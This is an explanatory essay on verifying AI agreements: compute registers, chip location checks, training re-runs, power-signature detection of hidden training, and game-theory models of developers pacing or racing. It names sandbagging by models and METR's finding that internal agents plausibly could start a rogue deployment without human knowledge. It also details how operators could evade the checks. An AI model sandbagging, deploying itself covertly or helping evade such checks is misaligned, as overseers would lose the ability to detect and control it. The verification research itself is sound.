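The chips that train advanced AI models are physical objects that use a lot of electricity, so inspectors can count them as they counted missiles. But a developer can use the same chips to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions, and it is as hard to tell which from outside as it is to tell what a fermentation tank is for.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing a developer declared was what the developer says it was, and find out whether the developer did any undeclared computing, either in a known data centre or in a hidden one. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could probably do so within five years if they made a serious effort. They were much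 less hopeful about AI in mobile weapons, because armed forces would be reluctant to let anyone examine the weapons.

Governments could give each advanced chip an identity and record its owners from manufacture to disposal, as nuclear inspectors do with uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such a register. It could help confirm that a developer has kept a promise to stay below some amount of computing power, because a developer cannot perform more operations than its chips allow. A register needs no new technology, but companies have already sold millions of chips without one. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that tracking becomes harder as sellers spread chips among many small buyers, and suggests that governments encourage those buyers to rent computing power in large data centres instead.

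Inspectors would also need to know that the chips are where their owners say they are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check this with features that advanced chips already have. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times its reply, which uses a secret key built into the chip. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply but could not speed it up. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported chips.

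A state could evade these checks by extracting the key and putting it in a device near the server, or by using unregistered chips. Harack and colleagues note that the stock of chips is finite, so the more of it inspectors account for, the less is available for secret work. However, even a small gap can be enough. A register covering 99 per cent of 10 million chips would miss 100,000, and Baker and colleagues count thousands of chips running for several months as large-scale use. Inspectors in South Africa had to reconstruct the output of one plant, whereas AI inspectors would have to do the same for every chip factory and also look for secret ones.

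**Re-running part of the training.** If a developer declares how it trained a model, inspectors can repeat some of the work and see whether they get the same result. *SciCheck* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The developer divides the training run into short segments. For each one, it saves the model's weights at the start and end and records which data it used.
2. It publishes a hash that covers these records, so that it cannot change them later.
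3. A random draw, which nobody could have predicted when the developer published the hash, picks a few segments.
4. The inspector restores the starting weights, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the weights the developer recorded at the end of the segment. The inspector judges any difference against how far the weights moved during the segment.

This works for the same reason as the New START inspections: the developer has to commit before it knows what the inspector will check. If a developer faked 1 per cent of the segments in a long run, 100 random checks would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one fake, and 300 checks would have a 95 per cent chance. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes another design, in which the developer declares its training method beforehand. The inspector then checks a signed record of every update to the model and rejects the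 run if any part of the record is missing or if the method differs from the declared one.

These checks can confirm a promise about how a developer trained a particular model, such as which data or how much computing it used, but they cannot rule out that the developer trained a second model without disclosing it. Baker and colleagues also say that detecting code and data designed to pass a partial re-run is an unsolved problem.

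Re-running would normally require the inspector to handle the model's weights, which the developer wants to keep secret. Harack and colleagues suggest that rival states could jointly build and guard a neutral data centre, though nobody has built one yet. The developer would send its encrypted files there, the centre would run the checks, and only the results would leave. The centre would be a very large information barrier, and the states would need to trust its hardware as much as arms inspectors would need to trust the box with the green light.

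Inspectors can look for undeclared training by measuring a data centre's power use. When many chips train one model together, they alternate between heavy calculation and exchanging results, usually about once a second, and their power use rises and falls with each cycle. Answering customers' questions produces a less regular pattern. A meter outside the operator's control could therefore help confirm a promise that a data centre is only serving customers, without revealing the customers' questions or the model's weights.

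Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated data to test whether power readings can reveal AI training. When the operator made no attempt to hide, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms 1 per cent of the time. Of the eight ways of hiding they tried, only drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle succeeded, hiding training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the method still detected at least 87 per cent of these runs. In small-scale tests, training disguised this way also needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to produce an equally good model. A real data centre may be messier than the simulation, and any other work with a similar rhythm would cause a false alarm.

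Earlier studies built software to recognise AI training. It was right about 97 or 98 per cent of the time, but its accuracy fell as low as 43 per cent against new disguises. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead used a sensor on one real chip's supply cable to record the current during permitted work, then flagged anything different. This caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

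At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before they acted. A worse problem is that an operator could secretly train a model while the inspectors made their reference recording. Mixing about 90 seconds of training into 28 minutes of permitted work made the detector miss one kind of disguised training completely, without causing extra alarms that might have warned the inspectors. So far, the evidence comes from one experiment with a small model.

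Secure hardware could also do some of the checking. Some leading chips already support confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed calculation without either seeing the other's data. A more ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), would put the chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks whether each use follows agreed rules. In principle, this could confirm almost any promise that can be written as a rule about computation, including a limit on the size of training runs or a requirement to test a model before releasing it.

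Harack and colleagues think engineers might develop and install separate devices, such as monitors on the network between chips, in as little as several months of focused work. Adding new mechanisms to the chips themselves would take years, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports an assessment that these have low technological readiness and no working prototypes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that older chips would remain in use for years with few or no guarantees. An owner might break into the case, or a manufacturer might hide a back door in the design. A state that suspected a back door could not examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

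These techniques are more useful together. To train in secret, a developer would have to obtain unregistered chips, or use registered ones without it showing in the power readings or the records. But Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to evade the technical checks until much more research is done, and that for now the most readily available sources of evidence are whistleblowers, interviews and spies.

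### What the measurements leave out

Even if all these checks worked perfectly, some promises would be much easier to verify than others, and promises about computing power are the easiest. Suppose a developer promises not to use more than 10²⁶ operations to train any model. If it has 10,000 chips and each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, it would need about 290 days to reach the limit. Inspectors who know these figures can work out when the developer could exceed it.

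However, people worry about computing power mainly because it helps to produce dangerous capabilities, and better algorithms can produce the same capabilities with less of it. If a developer finds a method that halves the computing a model needs, it can train a much better model while staying under the limit. The meters would show nothing unusual, because the discovery might consist of a few lines of code. Inspectors who re-ran the training could notice the new method, but the limit would not forbid it. An agreement could lower the limit as algorithms improve, provided developers reveal the improvements.

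Checking a promise about capability, such as not training past level T without safeguards S, requires testing the model itself. Hashes and re-running can establish that outsiders are testing the model the developer trained and deployed, not a weaker substitute. They don't improve the test, so if it is weak, verification only gives outsiders more confidence in a misleading score. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, where a model performs worse than it could, as an open problem in testing. Baker and colleagues caution that a verified score may have little to do with the danger people wanted to prevent.

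Many safeguards are also measurable. Secure hardware could show that every customer's question passes through an agreed filter, and outside experts could test security by trying to steal the weights. Promises that allow exceptions are harder to check, because inspectors cannot tell from a training log whether there was a real emergency.

Developers could copy the way arms control treaties handle exceptions. New START allowed either country to withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it had to give three months' notice and state what the events were. A country therefore had to use the exception openly, and could not excuse a secret breach by claiming afterwards that there had been an emergency. If a developer's promise included a similar duty of notice, inspectors would only need to check whether the notice came before the training continued. They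 would still have to take the stated reasons on trust, and a notice period might be too long for some real emergencies.

Promises about purpose are the hardest to check. A developer might promise to use a model only to defend computer networks, but a model that finds security flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Logs of requests to the model would often show whether it was used for defense or attack, but they are among the most sensitive records a company or an army has. As with the Soviet laboratories, people who know what the work is for may be the best source.

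To inspectors, a developer that intends to break its promise next spring looks the same as one that intends to keep it, until it orders chips or changes what its machines are doing. In the 1920s, a government that planned to build a forbidden battleship still needed years to finish it, which gave its rivals time to respond. New data centres also take time to build, but a developer that already has one could switch its chips from serving customers to training almost at once, much as an air force could have taken over airliners. If inspectors cannot detect plans, an agreement's effectiveness depends on how quickly others notice the switch and how much the developer can gain before they do.

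## How much must rival developers know about each other to slow down together?

Two recent papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh focus on how much a developer can gain before its rivals notice. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that it was very hard to get an enforceable agreement "where they slow down and we slow down". If both men meant what they said, the remaining problem is working out what each company would have to know about the other.

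Fudenberg and Koh study this question with two games, which are mathematical models of players who each choose what is best for themselves given what the others do. Neither game includes a government or a court. Both papers are drafts, and neither fits its game to data, so they are much more useful for showing which facts matter and why than for predicting what any company will do.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

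In the first game, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from zero (a pause) to one (racing at full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed rate g between zero and one. If both firms start at the threshold and develop at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their capabilities never exceed the threshold.

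Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk of disaster, λ, is a rate per unit of time. If λ stays at 0.7, for example, the firms have about a 50 per cent chance of avoiding disaster for one unit of time.

At full speed, a firm's own progress makes its profits grow at rate α, and its rival's progress makes them shrink at rate β, which is smaller than α. Firms discount future profits at rate r, which is higher for more impatient firms.

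If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains from its own extra speed and loses from its rival's. Profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and the price is the risk λ. But suppose a firm expects its rival to race whatever happens. It will then suffer from the rival's progress either way, so β drops out of the comparison, and slowing down costs it (1 − g)α. These two amounts are the cutoffs between three regions. (An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that neither firm can gain by departing from alone.)

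- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and firms that respond only to current capabilities and safety never keep pacing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not, because a leader would rather slow down for a while even beside a rival that never does.

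This assumes the risk is constant above the threshold. When the risk rises as AI gets further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective" risk, the constant risk that would make racing as attractive as it is under the rising risk.

Transparency does not help in the lowest region, where firms that can see each other perfectly still race because both think the profits justify the risk. The public may well disagree, since these firms count only the loss of their own future profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier for firms that cared about the wider damage.

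In the middle region, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can make that happen by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is at the threshold with a capability of 0.20 and its rival has reached 0.10. If the rival will join in once it catches up, the leader can slow down and both will stay safe. If the rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits by slowing down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing at once, about 1.5 per cent more, so it races.

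Firms in this region can keep each other pacing by threatening to race. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and races forever once it sees the other speed up. The threat deters a firm from speeding up only if its rival would notice soon enough.

### What a hidden lead is worth

So far each firm has seen the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm keeps each new AI model internal for a deployment lag of length L. Rivals cannot see the model during the lag, and it earns profits and creates risk only once released. A firm can therefore race secretly for L units of time before its rival can react, which gives it a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival can never close this lead because neither firm can go faster than full speed.

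B(L) is the value of cheating in this way. With a constant risk above the threshold, it works out as

B(L) = (1 − e^(−aL)) / a + e^(−aL) / b

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. The first part is what the cheater earns while its rival is still pacing, and the second is what it earns after the rival starts to race. With no lag, B(L) equals 1/b, the value of racing together from the start. As the lag grows, B(L) rises towards 1/a, the value of racing beside a rival that never notices. Pacing together is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), however long the lag. All these values are multiples of the firm's initial rate of profit, and they count only profits that today's choices can still affect.

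L* is the lag at which cheating and pacing are worth the same. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in the middle region, pacing can survive if and only if the actual lag, L, is at most L*. In the lowest region, pacing fails at any lag. In the highest region, it survives at any lag because racing is no better than pacing even if the rival never notices.

The table shows this for α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which put the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.0.

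| Risk λ | Value of pacing together | Value of cheating if the rival notices at once | Value of cheating if the rival never notices | Longest lag that pacing survives, L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.526 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.400 | No limit |

At a risk of 0.7, a lag of 0.1 makes cheating worth 0.387, so the firms keep pacing. A lag of 0.5 makes cheating worth 0.427, and pacing breaks down.

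The unit of time is abstract, so an L* of 0.20 is not a number of weeks or months, and the conversions below are not forecasts. With r at 3, a firm values profits one unit away at only 5 per cent of the same profits today. If the unit were a year, the firms would be implausibly impatient, and the longest tolerable lag at a risk of 0.7 would be about ten weeks. If they discounted the future at a more ordinary 10 per cent a year, the unit would be thirty years and the longest lag about six years.

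The direction of the effect is more useful than the numbers. Firms that consider the risk very high can tolerate much secrecy, because cheating would endanger the cheater too. Firms that think the risk barely justifies slowing down need to see each other's progress almost immediately. Faster safety research also makes secrecy less harmful. In the example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 raises L* from 0.20 to 0.55 at a risk of 0.7.

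Fudenberg and Koh conclude that a firm can benefit from committing to reveal its internal progress before release, because a rival that can see this progress has less reason to race. They suggest that an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with continuing access inside the company, could report it. Power meters and repeated training segments could also shorten the delay before the rival learns of it.

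The assumption that AI models create no risk until release is doubtful. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents used inside leading companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. If internal models are dangerous, a cheater faces the danger before it earns anything, which should make cheating less tempting than the table suggests. But everyone else also faces the danger throughout the lag, before they can see it.

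### Stopping first and stopping together

In the second game, from *Racing to Ruin*, each of two firms develops AI at full speed until it chooses to stop, and it cannot restart. The risk comes from developing AI, not from using it, so the risk ends once both have stopped, and they keep earning from what they have built.

Suppose each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational. The race then ends, at the latest, when the risk of going further outweighs the growth in profits for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops at this point knows its rival will see it and want to stop too, so the firms don't need to make any promises.

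Fudenberg and Koh then add two difficulties. First, news of a stop arrives after a random delay that averages 1/ω, where ω is the speed of detection. A firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped and the news has not yet arrived. Second, the rival may be a "crazy" type, which never stops. Fudenberg and Koh measure trust by the odds that a rival is rational, which is the chance that it is rational divided by the chance that it is not.

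Rational firms can end the race in two ways. One firm can stop first and hope that the other follows when it finds out, or both can stop at a time they both expect, without waiting for proof. Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also means that a firm loses less by breaking the plan to stop together. The firm can keep racing past the agreed time and stop only when it learns that its rival has stopped. If both firms do this, each waits for the other and neither stops.

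Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. Stopping together is then worth 10 times a firm's current rate of profit, racing forever is worth 1.18 times, and stopping beside a rival that never stops is worth 0.74 times. If news takes 3.3 units of time on average, there are three zones of trust:

- **Low trust.** If each firm thinks the chance that the other is rational is below about 7 per cent, neither ever stops and disaster is certain.
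- **Medium trust.** Between about 7 and 26 per cent, rational firms may stop immediately or may race forever, depending on what each expects of the other.
- **High trust.** Above about 26 per cent, a rational firm would rather stop first than race forever. Two rational firms may still fail to stop, but this becomes unlikely as trust grows. If the odds are twice the level at which this zone begins, the chance is at most 25 per cent, and if they are ten times that level, it is at most 1 per cent.

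These percentages are low because, in this example, stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever. If racing were worth more, the firms would need much more trust.

In the next table, trust stays at odds of 0.09, or about an 8 per cent chance that the rival is rational, while detection gets faster.

| Average delay before news | Stop at the agreed time | Race on until news arrives | Stop first | Race forever |
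|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1.0 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With the longest delay, rational firms can stop together because stopping at the agreed time is better than racing on until news arrives. When the average delay falls to 1.0, racing on becomes the better choice and the plan fails. Neither firm will stop first, because that is worse for it than racing forever, so better monitoring has made disaster certain. At a delay of 0.5, stopping first becomes slightly better than racing forever, so the race can again end, but only if one firm stops first and the other follows. The turning points are average delays of about 2.3 and 0.56.

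The recovery is only partial. At a delay of 0.5, the odds are barely inside the high-trust zone, and Fudenberg and Koh's upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever is still about 90 per cent. Instant detection would lower that limit to about 30 per cent, and lowering it further would require more trust.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discussed this paper in issue 468 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He concluded that slowing down will require companies to share information about the state of their AI development, along with tools to verify it. The paper supports this conclusion if the tools are fast enough. It also suggests that slightly better monitoring could make things worse for companies that barely trust each other. Clark quotes this result, but his conclusion doesn't account for it.

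Real developers can restart after a pause, but this game doesn't allow it. Fudenberg and Koh expect that allowing restarts would change the results. The threat of restarting could sustain an early stop, but similar threats could also prolong a race.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), which presents an older and better-known game, supports nearly the opposite advice. It found that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are.

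In one game-theory model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and μ, and chooses a level of safety between zero and one. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity, e. At an enmity of one, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster, and at zero the team doesn't mind who wins.

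If two teams have an enmity of one and a μ of 2, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose full safety and there is no disaster. Cutting safety by one percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point. It would also add a point of disaster risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so the team gains nothing.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams compensate by taking fewer safety precautions, and the chance of disaster rises to 33 per cent. If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses only as much safety as its lead allows. A leader with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which makes disaster 80 per cent likely. The chance of disaster averages 42 per cent over all possible leads.

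Even in this game, public information is sometimes safer than private information. When enmity and μ are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if nobody knows anything, 78 per cent if teams know only their own capability and 67 per cent if everyone knows everything. Real developers almost inevitably know something about their own capability, so the second and third cases are probably the realistic ones. Which of those two is safer depends on how much the teams mind losing.

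The two sets of results differ mainly because Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level only once. Teams learn about capabilities before the race but never see what the others do, so no team can make a promise that depends on a rival's behaviour or punish a rival for breaking one. Fudenberg and Koh point out that such a game leaves out the problem of observing each other and coordinating over time. In their games, information is useful because a firm can respond to it.

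The two models also reward developers differently. Armstrong and colleagues' race ends when one team wins, and even a close second gets nothing, which is why a narrow lead is so dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn profits continuously, so one that falls slightly behind earns slightly less. If people who run AI companies believe that whoever first builds a sufficiently powerful system will win everything, Armstrong and colleagues' model may describe their incentives better.

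A laboratory experiment gives some support to both sides. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants' position in the race affected how safely they behaved. They chose unsafe development less often when it carried a high risk for themselves, but competition led some of them to choose it even then. The paper recommends transparency, monitoring and credible commitments to reduce the pressure to match a rival's unsafe behaviour. Yet participants can react to falling behind only if they have some idea of where they stand, and that is the information Armstrong and colleagues worried about. Participants in an experiment also risk far less than a company does.

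The same report on a rival's capability could therefore reassure a developer that the rival is keeping a deal and, if the deal later fails, show the developer how close the race is. Two developers that have promised not to train past capability level T without safeguards S could reduce this problem by using an inspector who tells each of them only whether the other has passed T without S, not how far ahead or behind it is. Competition law may also limit what the companies can tell each other directly. Using an inspector this way works less well if one developer is far ahead when they agree. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing, the leader decides whether to wait for its rival partly based on the size of the gap. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and so to reach an agreement.

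### How long AI models stay out of sight

Little public evidence shows how long the deployment lag is. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. The company had released the first version about seven months before he wrote and a revised version about three months before. The gap between training and release was therefore two to five months if he meant the first version, and six to nine months if he meant the revised one. This is one model from a period when AI companies worked quite differently, so it is a poor guide to 2026.

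More recent evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR's staff had access to the companies' most capable internal models, but everyone else had to wait for its conclusions until 19 May, about nine weeks after the period ended. This reporting delay does not show how old the models were by then. Some may have existed long before February or reached the public before May. Still, METR could see the internal models well before a rival could read its report, which suggests that much of the lag comes from how companies and evaluators arrange disclosure.

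News of a pause can also arrive late. OpenAI has described pausing the internal deployment of a new model after incidents during its use. Its account covers the safeguards it built during the pause, so readers learned of the pause only afterwards, and from the company itself. In the terms of *Racing to Ruin*, a rival that might have slowed down too had no signal to respond to.

A lag measured in months may also understate the problem. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the important quantity is how far a firm can get ahead before its rival notices. If AI systems triple the speed of AI research, a firm will be able to make as much hidden progress in three months as it can now make in nine. Developers that wanted to keep pacing would then have to disclose their progress three times as quickly to keep the hidden lead from growing.

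### What a rival has to see

In both games, the useful information is about a rival's conduct. Firms need to learn quickly how capable the rival's best internal model is in the pacing game, and whether the rival has stopped in the stopping game. The results hold without any firm reading another firm's memos or listening to its meetings.

This is partly because Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms already know much of what they might look for in a memo: how large the risk is, where the safety threshold lies and how patient the other firm is. Real developers disagree about all of these. In the first worked example, a developer that puts the risk at 0.9 would gladly pace, but a rival that privately puts it at 0.4 would break the agreement as soon as it could, even if it expected to be caught at once. Until then, an inspector who measured only capability could not tell the two apart. The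 rival's internal risk estimates could reveal the difference beforehand.

Evidence about reasoning could also show whether a rival is the type that never stops. In the second example, with an average delay of 1.0, firms that see an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational are certain to race. Racing would no longer be certain if the delay fell to 0.56 or if their estimate rose to just over 11 per cent. A small increase in trust can therefore have the same effect as a large improvement in monitoring.

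Developers can build this trust without disclosing their internal deliberations. A company that has already given up revenue to delay a dangerous model, or has let inspectors in when it could have refused, has given rivals evidence of its priorities. Its internal records might add to this evidence, but staff who expect a rival to read them have a strong incentive to write as if they would be willing to stop.

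## How does a company's secrecy differ from a state's?

In Fudenberg and Koh's games, a firm whose rival breaks a promise can only respond by racing, because the games include no government. Real developers operate under a government, the common power that Hobbes's parties lacked. A court can enforce a company's contracts, make it pay damages and order it to hand over its emails. No court can do this to the United States on China's behalf unless both governments agree. A company's promise should therefore be easier to check and enforce than a state's. But a democratic government has a legislature that can demand answers, voters who can remove it and rules that eventually open many of its files. A company has none of these, and its board can rewrite a safety framework in a day.

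### Trade secrets and classified files

A company's secrecy depends mainly on trade-secret law and contracts. Under American law, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors don't know it. A training method can easily qualify, and so can a list of failed experiments, since a rival would save money by not repeating them. The protection lasts until the information gets out. Confidentiality contracts with staff, suppliers and testers can cover much more, including facts that would merely embarrass the company.

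Governments classify information whose release they say would damage national security, and leaking it can be a crime. President Obama's 2009 order on classification forbade officials to classify anything to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but the ban is hard to enforce because outsiders can't see what officials have classified. The order also limited classification to 25 years for most records of historical value, with exceptions. No similar rule requires a company to open its archive, and a company may lawfully delete most old emails unless it must keep them for a lawsuit or regulation.

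Even in a democracy, very few people outside the executive can see the most secret programmes. In the United States, according to Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), the Defense Department protects its most sensitive technology in Special Access Programs. If the secretary of defense "waives" normal reporting for one of them, only four people on each of the relevant congressional committees learn the details. The president normally has to tell the intelligence committees about a covert action within 48 hours of approving it and before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances, he can limit this notice to eight congressional leaders, and he can renew the restriction after 180 days. Patell and Guest think these exceptions could keep Congress as a whole uninformed indefinitely.

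A company can normally choose whom to admit until someone with legal power demands its documents. But a rival that suspects wrongdoing usually needs some evidence before a court will help it get more. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI engineers to obtain secrets about the Grok chatbot. The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge* reports that Judge Rita Lin rejected the first complaint in February 2026 and the revised one in June. She found that xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI itself had induced anyone to steal, and that asking a job candidate about past work is not inducement. Someone who suspects a developer of secretly training past capability level T would face the same difficulty, because the best evidence is inside the company.

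| | A company | A government |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground for secrecy | Trade-secret law and confidentiality contracts | Classification rules, with criminal penalties for leaks |
| Who may lawfully look in | Directors, anyone the company admits, and courts or regulators with the power to demand documents | Officials with clearance and some legislators, sometimes only eight; foreign inspectors only by agreement |
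| How long secrecy lasts | As long as the company can keep the secret | Often decades, with automatic release of some records |
| Who can punish a broken promise | Courts, if someone has the right to sue; regulators; staff, investors and customers who leave | Voters, legislators and domestic courts; other governments mainly by retaliating |
| What it takes to rewrite the promise | A decision by the board or executives, unless a contract or law fixes the terms | A new law or formal withdrawal for statutes and treaties; an executive order for many policies |

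### Do staff, investors and customers stand in for a public?

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Few electorates can remove their leaders so quickly. But the employees had no detailed account of the board's reasons, and many of them expected to profit from a share sale that the dismissal had put at risk. Although their letter was good evidence that the company could not function without Altman's supporters, it was a poor guide to whether he had misled the board.

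OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary saying that the previous board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or finances, and that his conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full findings, so outsiders could not tell what had caused the breakdown. The investigators had seen much of the deliberation, but they reported to the company's directors, who decided what to release. The Church committee, by contrast, published its report on the CIA's assassination plots over President Ford's objections.

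Two months later the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would handle powerful AI responsibly, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Within days of the article, Altman apologised and OpenAI began releasing former employees from the terms. He said he had not known that the company could take back shares, but Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave it this power.

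These agreements fail Dennis Thompson's test for democratic secrecy, because their existence was secret. They also made the silence of former staff misleading. Someone who noticed that few of them criticised OpenAI's safety work might have been reassured, without knowing that criticism could cost them a fortune. Staff are probably the best-informed substitute a company has for a public, but only if they can speak. Some now do. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* links growing public alarm to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone within the decade.

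Investors and customers are weaker substitutes. Large investors can ask for information before investing, but many of them would profit if a developer broke a promise and produced a better model sooner. Customers can judge a model's price and quality but not whether its developer trained it with safeguards S in place. They may even object when developers slow down. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit filed that September claiming that the companies coordinated to slow AI development and that this could harm paid subscribers.

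### What Musk's lawsuit brought out

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, claiming that its leaders had betrayed the founding mission by building a business. OpenAI replied that it had never made a binding agreement to remain purely nonprofit, and that advanced AI required far more money than donations could provide.

The lawsuit revealed evidence that OpenAI had not published. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, testified that before Altman's dismissal in 2023, he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He sent it by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. The court also released entries from a journal that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept in 2017. In one, he wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit,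 because this would turn out to be a lie if they changed its form a few months later. OpenAI said that Musk had taken the entries out of context. Even so, such a journal could reveal the kind of mental reservation Kant described.

However, the evidence came out about nine years after Brockman wrote the journal, and it did not lead to a ruling on the promise. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* puts the deadlines for the three claims between August 2021 and August 2022. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* reports that the court found he knew, or should have known, about the shift towards profit years earlier. The judge adopted the jury's finding and dismissed the case, and Musk said he would appeal. By July, xAI had also appealed in the trade-secret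 case.

Musk had mixed motives for suing, since he runs a competing company and had proposed in 2018 that he take control of OpenAI or merge it into Tesla. But Schultz observed that opposition parties have a reason to look for evidence that a government's friends would leave alone, and the same applies to a business rival. Public officials can also look for such evidence, and they have less of a stake in the outcome. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities there, let OpenAI restructure only after it accepted conditions, including that a safety committee of the nonprofit would keep the power to halt a model's release. OpenAI's board cannot cancel this promise just by voting to, because officials outside the company can enforce it.

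### Why rivals risk breaking the law by slowing down together

Courts can force a company to open its files, but antitrust law discourages it from opening them to competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the two ways courts judge such agreements. Under the "rule of reason", a court weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. Other agreements, including those whose only purpose is to fix prices or restrict output, are illegal "per se", which means the court does not consider their benefits. A promise among developers to slow down could count as a restriction on output, in which case a good safety argument would probably not make it legal.

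In 1978, a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from the dangers of cheap engineering. The Court refused to weigh that danger against the loss of competition. Holland & Knight therefore think the form of an agreement matters a great deal. Developers that pool money for safety research while each sets its own timetable are in a much better legal position than developers that agree to slow down.

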